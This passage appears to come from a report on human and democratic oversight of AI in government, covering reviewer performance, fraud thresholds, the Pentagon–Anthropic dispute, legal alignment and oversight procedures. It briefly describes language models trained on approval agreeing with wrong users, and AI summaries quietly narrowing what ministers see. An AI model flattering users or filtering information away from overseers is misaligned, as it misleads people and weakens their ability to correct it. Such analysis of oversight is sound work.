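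The average hides a large split. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Two tasks from one set of experiments, with the same type of screen and an equally accurate AI, show the difference:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
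| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. If so, governments have a problem, since they often adopt a system because it predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to correct it. Green also makes this point, and adds that judging someone else's prediction can be harder than making one.

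This result doesn't cover every kind of review. A person looking at a bird photograph has the same information as the AI, but a caseworker with a payslip has information the system never received. The caseworker may judge that case better, even if the system is more accurate overall.

More capable AI has not changed the pattern so far. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and pool 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new to the analysis. People working with AI performed 0.53 standard deviations better than people working alone. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

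Sánchez describes a trial that shows how this can happen with a language model. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, and half of the doctors had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little, though they may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression. Models have since become much stronger, and a bigger gap between model and reviewer could make it even harder for the reviewer to know when to disagree.

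Developers of AI agents nevertheless depend heavily on human evaluation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that the usual models of human oversight assume a classifier that gives its output to a person. Someone checking the benefits agent would also have to judge which records it searched and which it ignored, and none of the experiments above tested whether reviewers can do this.

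### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when a system fails, despite having had little control over what happened. Blaming the operator protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly at fault because she had been streaming a television show on her phone, but Uber had also given her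 the dull job of monitoring a car that rarely required her to intervene.

Green describes a case in which Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had himself said that the software was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Some of the blame was fair because the officers could have checked the match, but they had not chosen to give investigators a tool that was nearly always wrong.

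### Losing the skill to review

Reviewers may also get worse at the task as they rely on the system. Sánchez found only one study that measured this directly in doctors. That study, by Budzyń and colleagues, covered 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies (examinations of the bowel) at four Polish centres. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced a system that highlights possible growths. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of these unaided procedures before the system was introduced and 22.4% after.

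The decline may have had other causes, such as a change in the patients, and nobody knows whether it lasted. In a separate trial, a similar system raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8% while it was switched on. If the effect is real, patients could therefore benefit from the system even as their doctors become less able to notice its mistakes. An agency could have caseworkers decide some files without the system to keep in practice, and compare their results on those files from year to year.

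### What has improved review

The most promising change to the screen is to show the advice only after people have made their own decision. In Green and Chen's comparison of formats, participants who made their own estimate before seeing the score and then revised it were the most accurate in both the court and the loan cases. They still could not judge how accurate the score was, so the format improved their answers but did not make them good overseers. It also takes longer, which is a problem for a clerk who has 30 seconds per file.

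Explanations have a mixed record. Green cites studies in which they made people trust wrong advice more, and the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit. The 2026 meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, found that people gained more from AI that explained itself, but it compared different experiments, so something else about those experiments may account for the gain. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research that may reconcile these results by showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, a reviewer can easily check "The record shows no contribution for March" against a payslip, but cannot easily check a list of sixty weighted factors.

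Training has helped less than one might hope. Green and Chen told one group the true outcome after every case, which is better feedback than most officials get, but this group did not reliably outperform people who saw no score. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, wrong suggestions from a language model made 44 doctors' reasoning less accurate, even though they had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

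Sending reviewers only selected cases looks more effective, at least in theory. Suppose the system in the earlier example flags 500 uncertain cases containing 120 of its 200 errors. The error rate among these cases is 24%, well above the reviewer's break-even point of 11%. If she performs as before, she corrects 48 errors and adds 19, so the total number of errors falls from 200 to 171 instead of rising to 610. She also has twenty times as long for each case. If that raised her catch rate to 70%, the total would be 135.

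Under this approach, nobody reviews the other 9,500 cases, so the 80 errors in them are missed. The approach also works only if the system is uncertain about the cases it is likely to get wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to reach the same reliability. An agency therefore can't tell from a system's accuracy how many reviewers it will need.

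The best real-world evidence for dividing work between people and AI is a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 participants. Software scored each mammogram, sent most of them to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women this way, against 5.0 with the usual two readers, and did 44% less reading. The rate of false alarms among healthy women was no higher. The trial shows that people and AI can do better together when the organisation designs the work around what each does well. Because it compared radiologists with and without AI, it does not show how often they corrected the software.

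An agency could test its reviewers by mixing closed files with known answers into their normal work. A few hundred files with deliberate errors and a few thousand without would give usable estimates of how often reviewers catch errors and how often they override correct decisions.

### Premise 4 and the individual reviewer

According to premise 4 of the sceptical argument, adding a human reviewer does not restore the inquiry into why a decision was made or whether the system is still the one that was approved. The premise is right about the second inquiry when people review one case at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time and had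 not recognised how poor the model was.

For the first inquiry, the answer depends on what evidence the reviewer has besides the output. An investigator who sees only the warehouse worker's score of 0.81 cannot find out why it is high, and the experiments suggest that the number will influence the investigator anyway. A caseworker who has the payslip can establish that the refusal was wrong and correct it, even without being able to explain the system. Green acknowledges a similar case in Allegheny County, where child-welfare staff overrode many of the model's errors. They could also consult the allegation and the family's records, which probably helped.

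The premise therefore does not hold for all reviewers, but it is accurate for a situation that many laws permit, where an official with little time and no independent evidence reviews a recommendation from a system more accurate than they are.

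## What democratic control adds

Even a perfect reviewer only checks whether the agency has applied its policy correctly. Someone else chose the policy, and part of that choice can be hidden in a software settings file. The warehouse worker's payments were delayed because her fraud score of 0.81 was above the threshold of 0.75, which an engineer at the supplier may have picked as a default.

### What a fraud threshold decides

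Suppose the agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 4,000 are false, and its model is calibrated, so that about 60% of the claims it scores at 0.60 are false. The threshold determines how many people the agency investigates:

| Threshold | False claims caught | Honest claimants delayed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1,200 | 300 |
| 0.50 | 2,400 | 1,100 |
| 0.25 | 3,450 | 3,050 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.50 catches another 1,200 false claims and delays payments to another 800 honest people. A better model would improve these numbers, but someone would still have to choose the threshold.

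That choice implies a view about how bad each error is. Let *b* be the benefit of catching one false claim and *h* the harm of delaying one honest payment. If a claim has a probability *p* of being false, flagging it does more good than harm when *p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *h*, or *p* > *h* / (*b* + *h*). A threshold of 0.75 therefore makes sense if delaying an honest payment is three times as bad as missing a false claim, 0.50 if the two errors are equally bad, and 0.25 if missing a false claim is three times as bad.

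Data cannot settle that ratio, and the law may not settle it either. If the statute lets the agency delay payment on "reasonable suspicion", a court might accept all three thresholds. The agency could publish its threshold, treat identical files the same way and give everyone a hearing without any elected politician having considered how many honest people should wait for their money.

In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons borrows Langdon Winner's term "incidentally political" for technology whose design settles a dispute within a community, and warns that governments can make political decisions through technical choices that look harmless. A legislature cannot vote on every setting, and Bogiatzis-Gibbons agrees that the public need not guide every technical decision. A workable test for whether a setting needs public guidance is whether people would still disagree about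 it after agreeing on all the facts. They would disagree about the threshold, but probably not about how many processors to use for training.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons distinguishes a weak form of democratic control from a strong one. The weak form covers only governments, and requires that citizens know which systems their government uses, that valid laws voters can influence govern that use, and that an authority independent of the executive supervise it. The strong form also covers private AI and whether AI should be used at all in an area such as child protection. The weak form is enough to bring the fraud threshold under public control.

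### Authorisation, public justification and the power to reverse

Authorisation means that people with a public mandate have granted the power to use a system for a given purpose. They can do this even if the system is opaque. A parliament could limit the agency to delaying 400 honest claimants per 100,000 claims without understanding the model's parameters, and the agency could count those claimants as investigators cleared their files. Changes to the system are a bigger problem. If retraining raises the number from 300 to 900, the agency has exceeded its authority even though the threshold is still 0.75. Authorisation should therefore cover results as well as settings.

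Public justification means giving people reasons for a policy that they can examine and dispute. A minister can defend the 0.75 threshold with the figures in the table, however opaque the model is. Opacity matters more if the dispute is about what the model relies on. Voters who accept the threshold may still object to a model that penalises certain districts. The minister could report tests of particular factors but not a complete list of what influences the score. The agency would also have to update the figures whenever the system changed.

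The power to reverse is the ability of voters or their representatives to change a system or end its use. This power hardly depends on understanding the model, because a minister can order an agency to switch off a system that nobody can explain. But reversal may be difficult if the agency has dismissed the staff who used to do the work, or if the supplier has retired the version that a new government wants back. Bogiatzis-Gibbons cites Kentucky, where officials withdrew an error-prone fraud detection system but social workers did not regain the role and skills they had lost.

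### Why the public is owed an explanation

The legal rights to an explanation mostly belong to the person affected by a decision. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues that those who govern through algorithms owe explanations primarily to the whole political community.

Lazar starts from the idea that power over other people threatens their freedom, equality and collective self-government, even if it is used well. The powerful must therefore follow proper procedures and have a right to their power, as well as achieve good results. In a democracy, that right comes from public authorisation, which the public cannot meaningfully give or withdraw unless it can find out how the power is used.

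To illustrate the last step, Lazar imagines a town that chooses 100 litter constables by a secret computerised draw and keeps no record. When a constable orders a passer-by to pick up some litter, neither can establish that the constable has any authority. Lazar concludes that the town tried to grant authority and failed.

The public can have a complaint even when the person affected does not. If an agency catches a real fraudster by using a threshold that nobody authorised, the fraudster may have little to object to. Other citizens still have grounds to object, because someone has used public power without their permission.

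The explanation should let a reasonably competent citizen tell which rules and evidence the system used, whether small changes in the data would have changed the result, and who authorised whom to make the decision. It need not describe the inside of the model. If publishing details would help people evade the system, the government can explain them to elected representatives in private. For example, the benefits agency could show a parliamentary committee the factors in its fraud model without telling fraudsters how to avoid a high score.

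Lazar also thinks relying on models that even scientists cannot understand makes a community less self-governing, much as following horoscopes makes a person less self-governing even if they do well by it. This comparison seems too harsh on a community that deliberately chose a model and tested it, since nobody has tested the horoscope. Lazar accepts opacity in medicine, where trials can verify that a treatment works, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to recover.

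The fraud model does worse on these conditions. Investigators check only the claims it flags, so the agency does not learn how many false claims the model misses. Claimants and the agency also have partly opposed interests, because a delayed payment saves the agency money, at least for a while. Investigating a random sample of unflagged claims would help with verification but not with the conflict of interest.

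### Officials who keep only formal authority

Ministers can explain an AI system to the public only as well as they understand what it does. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues that officials can keep the formal right to decide while real control passes to the systems that select, rank and summarise information for them.

Niu takes the idea from imperial China, where emperors had the final say but could not read every report. In the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs began by carrying urgent military orders and later gained the authority to send some reports ahead and hold others back. This let them decide what the emperor treated as urgent. Under the earlier Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor, called it a horse, and later prosecuted officials who had said it was a deer. Niu compares this with training language models on human approval, which can reward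 them for agreeing with users who are wrong.

In the benefits agency, an AI system might summarise 2,000 complaints a month for the minister. If 60 of them concern sick leave and the summary covers only the ten most common topics, the minister may never hear about the problem, even though nobody has lied and the minister still signs every policy.

Niu also compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found fewer publicly recorded AI failures in those with more capable and digitised governments, after accounting for growth in AI activity. Niu suggests that such governments may resolve failures internally, where voters cannot see them. But the comparison is weak evidence for the theory, because the same pattern would appear if capable governments had fewer failures.

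Civil servants also filter what ministers see. AI could make this worse because the same model may filter information for many departments, and approving its polished draft takes much less effort than checking the records behind it. Niu recommends "auditable friction", meaning deliberate checks that leave a record. One check that takes little work would be for the minister's office to read 100 randomly chosen complaints each month. Each sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one complaint about sick leave.

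### The comparison with central banks

Democracies already delegate important decisions to experts whose reasoning most people cannot follow. Few voters or legislators could check the economic models that a central bank uses to set interest rates, yet many democracies have made their central banks independent. A defender of opaque AI could argue that a fraud-detection model should be treated the same way if it gets good results.

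This delegation has safeguards, however. In Britain, the elected government sets the inflation target, currently 2%, and a committee at the Bank of England chooses the interest rate to meet it. The Bank publishes the committee's minutes and each member's vote. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why and what the Bank will do about it. Members serve fixed terms and answer questions from a parliamentary committee, and Parliament can change the law that gives them their power.

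The comparison with central banking shows that the public need not understand every calculation made in its name. It also suggests how to delegate the fraud model. Elected politicians would limit how many honest claimants the model may delay, engineers would choose a model that stays within that limit, and the agency would publish the results and explain any breach. An engineer who set the limit alone would be more like a central banker who chose a private inflation target.

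Even with these safeguards, the benefits agency would be harder to check than a central bank. Most people notice rising prices, which a separate statistics office measures, but few notice delayed benefits, and the agency would count its own errors. Goals and methods are also hard to separate, because different methods of reaching the same goal can affect different people. Interest rates affect borrowers and savers differently, and two fraud models that each delay benefits for 300 honest people may affect different groups.

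Voters may not care about those groups, or may want them treated badly. Katyal draws on the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely, who argued that courts should step in when the political process disregards minorities. If a majority voted for a lower threshold for foreign-born claimants, the policy would be democratically authorised but could still violate their right to equal treatment. Democratic control therefore cannot replace the protection courts provide.

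### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A private developer can influence public decisions in many places at once. Lazar notes that anyone who wanted to shape bail decisions across many American jurisdictions once had to go through legislatures or courts. The head of the company behind the COMPAS risk tool could instead shape them by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

A dispute between the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) and the AI company Anthropic raised the question of who should limit how governments use AI. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department had used a version of Anthropic's Claude model since March 2025 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department later demanded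 permission for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. In late February and early March 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk.

Both sides appealed to democratic authority. Trump said decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations and said that "unelected tech executives" should not decide the fate of the armed forces. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) is a statement from a policy institute that supports the government's position. It accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to an essential supplier keeping control over lawful military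 uses.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The government is right that voters never gave Anthropic a mandate to set military policy. But a contract term is a weak veto if the customer can buy elsewhere, and Hegseth said many other suppliers were available. The term would give a company much more power if it were the only supplier. The phrase "all lawful uses" is also flawed, because it leaves the decision to the executive wherever Congress has not legislated. Congress has a stronger democratic claim than either side to set the limits, and a statute would bind every supplier and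 every later administration.

Two courts reached opposite results under different laws. In August 2026, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, though the department remained free to choose another supplier. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model, and that the department tested each new model before using it. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

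In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a 2018 procurement law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the majority saw balancing the risks of new technology as the secretary's responsibility. The majority also found ample support for the department's conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before ruling, the court asked whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

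Even if a supplier cannot alter a deployed model, it still decides how to train the next one, and tests before deployment may miss a hidden fault. Concern about a supplier's influence is therefore reasonable, but it applies to every company that supplies opaque models. This makes it a clearer reason to test all these companies' models more strictly than to exclude one company.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, and the ruling stands in the meantime. On that date, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably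 agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Building AI systems to follow the law

If public law should set the limits on AI systems, developers could train the systems to follow it. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) call this "legal alignment" in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. At present, the principles used to train models are largely written by the companies that develop them, often with little public input. Democratic laws have a better claim to guide these systems because they come from institutions that answer to the public.

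The proposal has three parts. Developers could train AI systems to comply with legal rules, including rules that formally bind only people, so that an agent selling a product would not make fraudulent claims. They could adapt methods of legal interpretation for cases the rules do not clearly cover. They could also use legal concepts as models for making AI systems reliable and trustworthy.

A legally aligned benefits agent would refuse a manager's instruction to reject foreign-born claimants. It would also have to change when the law did. If parliament reduced the required contribution period from twelve months to ten, an agent that still applied the old rule would be stable but undemocratic. Kolt and colleagues suggest giving systems access to regularly updated legal databases.

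Vague law is harder to follow. An agent that follows the literal text of the benefits statute might refuse the warehouse worker over her unreported month, while one that considers the statute's purpose might approve her claim. Kolt and colleagues list the choice of interpretive method as a design decision, so a developer could end up deciding her case. The law may also not address some questions, such as where to set the fraud threshold.

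Different countries' laws can also conflict when an AI agent runs on servers in one country, serves a user in another and affects people in a third. Kolt and colleagues note that legislators, courts, developers or users might decide which country's law applies, but they leave open who should.

Unjust law is the most serious difficulty. Some governments make law without democratic consent, and elected majorities can pass laws that persecute minorities. Human officials sometimes refuse to enforce such laws, or enforce them slowly, but an AI agent trained only to obey the law would do neither. Kolt and colleagues describe legal alignment as a "lower bound", which leaves room for ethical limits beyond the law. But developers who choose those limits face the objection the Pentagon made to Anthropic's terms.

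## Procedures for public bodies that adopt AI

An agency chooses its fraud threshold, its supplier and its investigators' workload before any claim arrives. Green wants the main check to happen at that stage and calls it institutional oversight, meaning control over whether and how an agency uses a system rather than review of individual outputs.

Suppose the benefits agency has not yet installed its fraud model. The supplier has tested it only on claims from another country, keeps the code secret and will retrain the model every year. The agency plans to delay payment on any claim that scores above 0.75. An investigator will then read the file and decide whether the payment stays on hold.

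### Evidence first, then public approval

In the first stage of Green's procedure, the agency writes a report justifying the system. It first checks whether the system crosses a red line, meaning a use that no accuracy or human review could make acceptable. Green counts police facial recognition as one. If the system crosses no red line, the agency asks how much human discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the model. To trust the model, the agency needs accurate and fair results on the specific task, an outcome it can measure, and access to the code, the training data and the development process. These tests are stricter when the stakes are higher.

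If a decision needs little discretion and the model used for it is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the deciding. People should decide alone when the decision needs a lot of discretion and the model is untrustworthy. In the mixed cases, people should decide, and the algorithm may help only if rigorous research shows that it improves their decisions.

The fraud model fails at once, because its code is secret and nobody has tested it on local claims. Suppose the supplier hands over the code and the model does well on the agency's closed cases. Choosing which files to read first is mostly prediction, so the model could do it. Delaying a payment takes more discretion, since an official may have to weigh a weak suspicion of fraud against the risk that the claimant will be evicted. The agency would therefore have to test its investigators as well as the model.

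Green recommends laboratory experiments for this, first with members of the public, who are quick and cheap to recruit, and then with staff. Suppose investigators read 500 closed files that the model flagged, of which 400 were false claims and 100 were honest:

| | Honest claims kept on hold | False claims kept on hold |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators cannot see the score | 30 | 320 |
| Investigators can see the score | 60 | 360 |

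Showing investigators the score stops another 40 false claims but delays payments to another 30 honest people. The threshold of 0.75 implies that delaying an honest payment is three times as bad as missing a false claim, so the 30 delays are as bad as missing 90 false claims and outweigh the 40 stopped. The agency should therefore let the model pick the files but hide the score from investigators. It could not have learned this from the model's accuracy alone.

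In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and may not use the system until the public or an elected body approves it. For local government, Green cites a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to report on any surveillance technology they want to use. The city council discusses the report in an open meeting and then votes. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests notice and comment, the procedure for making regulations.

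These two models differ more than the proposal suggests. A council can refuse, but in notice and comment the public has no veto. The agency must answer objections and justify its decision, but it still decides, subject to review by the courts. A vote in a legislative committee would be closer to what Green wants from the second stage.

### Building distrust into the office

Laux accepts the case for evidence but worries that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that democracies earn trust by institutionalising distrust, for example through elections and independent courts. Laux derives six principles for human oversight from this idea.

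The first is justification, which requires the agency to show that its overseers can do their job. Laux supports tests like the one above, but warns that written justifications can create false certainty where people disagree about what counts as a good result. The experiment can show how the score affects investigators, but not that delaying an honest person is three times as bad as missing a fraud. The agency's report should say who made that judgment.

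Periodical mandates limit how long a public body can keep the same outside auditor. An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient with the client, so a benefits agency, for example, might have to change auditors every four years. Each new auditor would need time to learn how the agency's system works, and Laux concedes that rotation can reduce expertise.

Collective decisions protect against a single careless or corrupt reviewer, and they may also be more accurate. If three investigators each judge a file correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). Laux notes that two people are almost always too few for this gain. The gain also shrinks if the same misleading score sways all three. Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023), in *'Team-in-the-loop'*, observe that teams already oversee many hospital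 decisions, but that junior members can be reluctant to question senior ones. The investigators should therefore record their views separately before they talk.

Laux uses "limited competence of institutions" to mean limited powers. The unit that sets the fraud threshold would not also hear appeals, and no single auditor would have the last word. Laux wants several oversight bodies with similar technical skills, so that they can check one another. Few benefits agencies could afford that alone, though a national government might.

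Under justiciability and accountability, the warehouse worker could appeal and go to court, and overseers who failed deliberately or negligently might have to pay damages. Liability makes sense for an auditor who signs off tests that never took place, but it would be unfair to a clerk who gets 30 seconds for each file.

The last principle, transparency, applies to the oversight as well as the model. The agency would publish, in language claimants can understand, how often its investigators correct errors and whether they use AI themselves.

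The six principles don't include a single point at which a system passes or fails, so they are less useful than Green's stages for stopping a bad purchase. They are more useful for detecting oversight that starts well but later weakens.

### A dossier, and courts that ask for an audit

Caputo leaves the decision to adopt a system with the agency and changes what happens in court. An agency that relies on an AI system to make rules or decide cases would have to keep a "Model and System Dossier". It would include:

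- what the system is for, and how far its output settles the decision
- where its data come from
- how well it performs, overall and for different groups
- how it failed under stress tests
- how the agency monitors it, and what triggers a review
- what explanations it can produce, and their known limits
- what has changed, and why
- which officials are responsible
- what the supplier's contract allows the agency to inspect

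High-stakes systems would need a fuller dossier than minor ones. The dossier would become part of the administrative record, the file of evidence that American courts examine when someone challenges an agency's decision.

Judges would then apply what Caputo calls "deference to audit". A judge cannot tell whether a neural network is well built, but can check whether the agency ran the tests a set standard requires and whether an independent auditor confirmed them. If so, the court would presume the technical side of the decision was reasonable. An agency that skipped the audit would face closer review. A claimant could still win against an audited agency by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests missed, but not by arguing that AI in general is untrustworthy.

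Under this procedure the agency could start using the fraud model without anyone's approval. Its dossier would show that nobody had tested the model on local claims, and the first claimant to sue could use that against the agency. If the yearly retraining later raised the error rate for people who had been on sick leave, the change log would record the date of the retraining, and the performance figures might show the increase. Whether an audit caught the problem would depend largely on who wrote the audit standard. If the standard did not require separate figures for people who had been on sick leave, the agency would pass, and the claimant would need evidence of the flaw that probably only the agency could produce.

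A court that finds a serious flaw must choose a remedy. Caputo warns that cancelling every decision could leave large numbers of claimants with their claims unresolved, including many whom the flaw did not affect. Judges might instead leave the decisions in place and send the matter back to the agency, unless the system had systematically denied benefits to eligible people.

Current records rules would not guarantee the evidence such a case needs. According to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Material that an agency relies on to make a decision may become one, but agencies may destroy some intermediate records after creating the next document. A dossier would need a stricter retention rule, at least for scores that people can still appeal.

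The three procedures would catch the fraud model's faults at different times:

| Fault | Green | Laux | Caputo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test on local claims | Blocks use until the agency runs one | Agency cannot justify the system | Court reviews the system more closely |
| Visible scores mislead investigators | Experiment reveals it before use | Tests and group decisions reduce it | Checks on override rates may reveal it |
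| Retraining harms one group | Monitoring may reveal it | A new auditor or an appeal may reveal it | Change log and group figures may reveal it |

An agency could combine these procedures. Green's is the strongest before adoption. Caputo's is better for later changes because it also defines when an update needs a new legal procedure.

### The rules that governments already have

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019. Before a federal department starts using a system, it must fill in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The answers give a risk score that puts the system on one of four levels. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. Level IV systems also need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

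Departments score themselves, and one that earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards may deduct 15% from its risk score. A system at 55%, just inside Level III, would then fall to Level II and no longer require a human decision-maker. Removing that requirement is defensible if the safeguards work better than a hurried reviewer would, but the questionnaire cannot establish whether they do.

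The American rules are in a memorandum known as M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). OMB is the White House budget office. For "high-impact" systems, agencies must:

- test the system before use
- assess its impact
- monitor it
- train its operators
- provide human oversight
- offer appeals
- take feedback from users and the public

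Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. An agency that cannot see the supplier's code has to test the system from outside, for example by sending it cases and recording the results.

OMB presumes that software for detecting benefit fraud is high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for a decision. An agency that disagrees must put its reasons in writing and publish a summary. But the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so the worker could not sue over a missing test. Caputo wants to put similar duties into administrative law so that courts can enforce them.

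Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. In it, the body must describe who the system will affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what the body will do if something goes wrong. The body must notify a regulator of the results, but it does not have to wait for permission. For benefits systems, this duty starts in December 2027, as do the other high-risk duties.

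| Rule | Who assesses | Who approves | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian directive | The department, with expert review from Level II | Department head at Level III, ministers at Level IV | Results of the assessment |
| M-25-21 | The agency, with an internal reviewer | The official who accepts the risk | Inventory, summaries of waivers |
| Article 27 | The agency | Nobody outside it | Summary in an EU database |

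These rules don't include a public vote, and none of the policies Green surveyed in 2022 required agencies to test people and algorithms together before use.

Public registers are less demanding, because they only show that a system exists and roughly what it does. Even so, agencies have been slow to fill them. The UK made its register mandatory for central government departments in February 2024. By January 2025 it held 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. In the EU database, entries on policing and migration will be hidden from the public.

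### What happened at the American deadline

American agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the required practices to high-impact systems or stop using them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 agencies had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed systems, and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. NASA kept its one high-impact system in use although the system's independent review was incomplete. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update and had not replied.

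Agencies have taken some systems out of the rules by reclassifying them. The Department of Energy relabelled two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These decisions may well be right, since an office assistant need not make decisions about people. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports a broader reinterpretation in August, when the government's personnel office said that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact. Yet M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening among the uses presumed to be high-impact.

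Waivers have been rare so far. OMB allows a waiver if a required practice would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency's chief AI officer must renew each waiver every year, report it to OMB and publish a summary.

The Department of Homeland Security has given its chief AI officer a much wider power to waive rules. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reports that the officer may waive any requirement in the department's directive, including its bans, as long as the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule" and that the directive provides for no independent review, notice to Congress or expiry date for waivers. An emergency might justify waiving a ban for a few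 days, but it would not justify a waiver with no expiry date.

### Cost, delay and paperwork

All these procedures need staff, and agencies are losing them. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes a US Department of Agriculture official on the effect of staff cuts there. A shortage of reviewers is a reason to check whole systems instead of every output, but the same cuts can remove the people who would check the systems. According to *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026), the US tax agency uses AI for hundreds of purposes and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

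Green would limit the full procedure to high-stakes uses. Caputo argues that one audit can serve many decisions. If a dossier and audit cost €400,000, an agency with 100,000 claims pays €4 per claim, but one with 2,000 claims pays €200. More broadly, Caputo expects the cost of oversight to grow more slowly than the complexity of the systems, because checking a result usually takes less work than producing it and auditors can automate much of the work. He accepts that the proposal fails if costs rise as fast as complexity. There is little evidence so far on whether they will.

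Agencies may also complete the forms without learning anything. A full set of completed compliance fields at Veterans Affairs does not show that the tests were sound. Green's experiments are harder to fake than a questionnaire because others can try to reproduce the numbers. An agency could still choose easy test cases, so the independent verification in Caputo's proposal matters. Veterans Affairs withdrew four systems, which is modest evidence that a deadline with a penalty can change what an agency does.

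### Suppliers with too much influence

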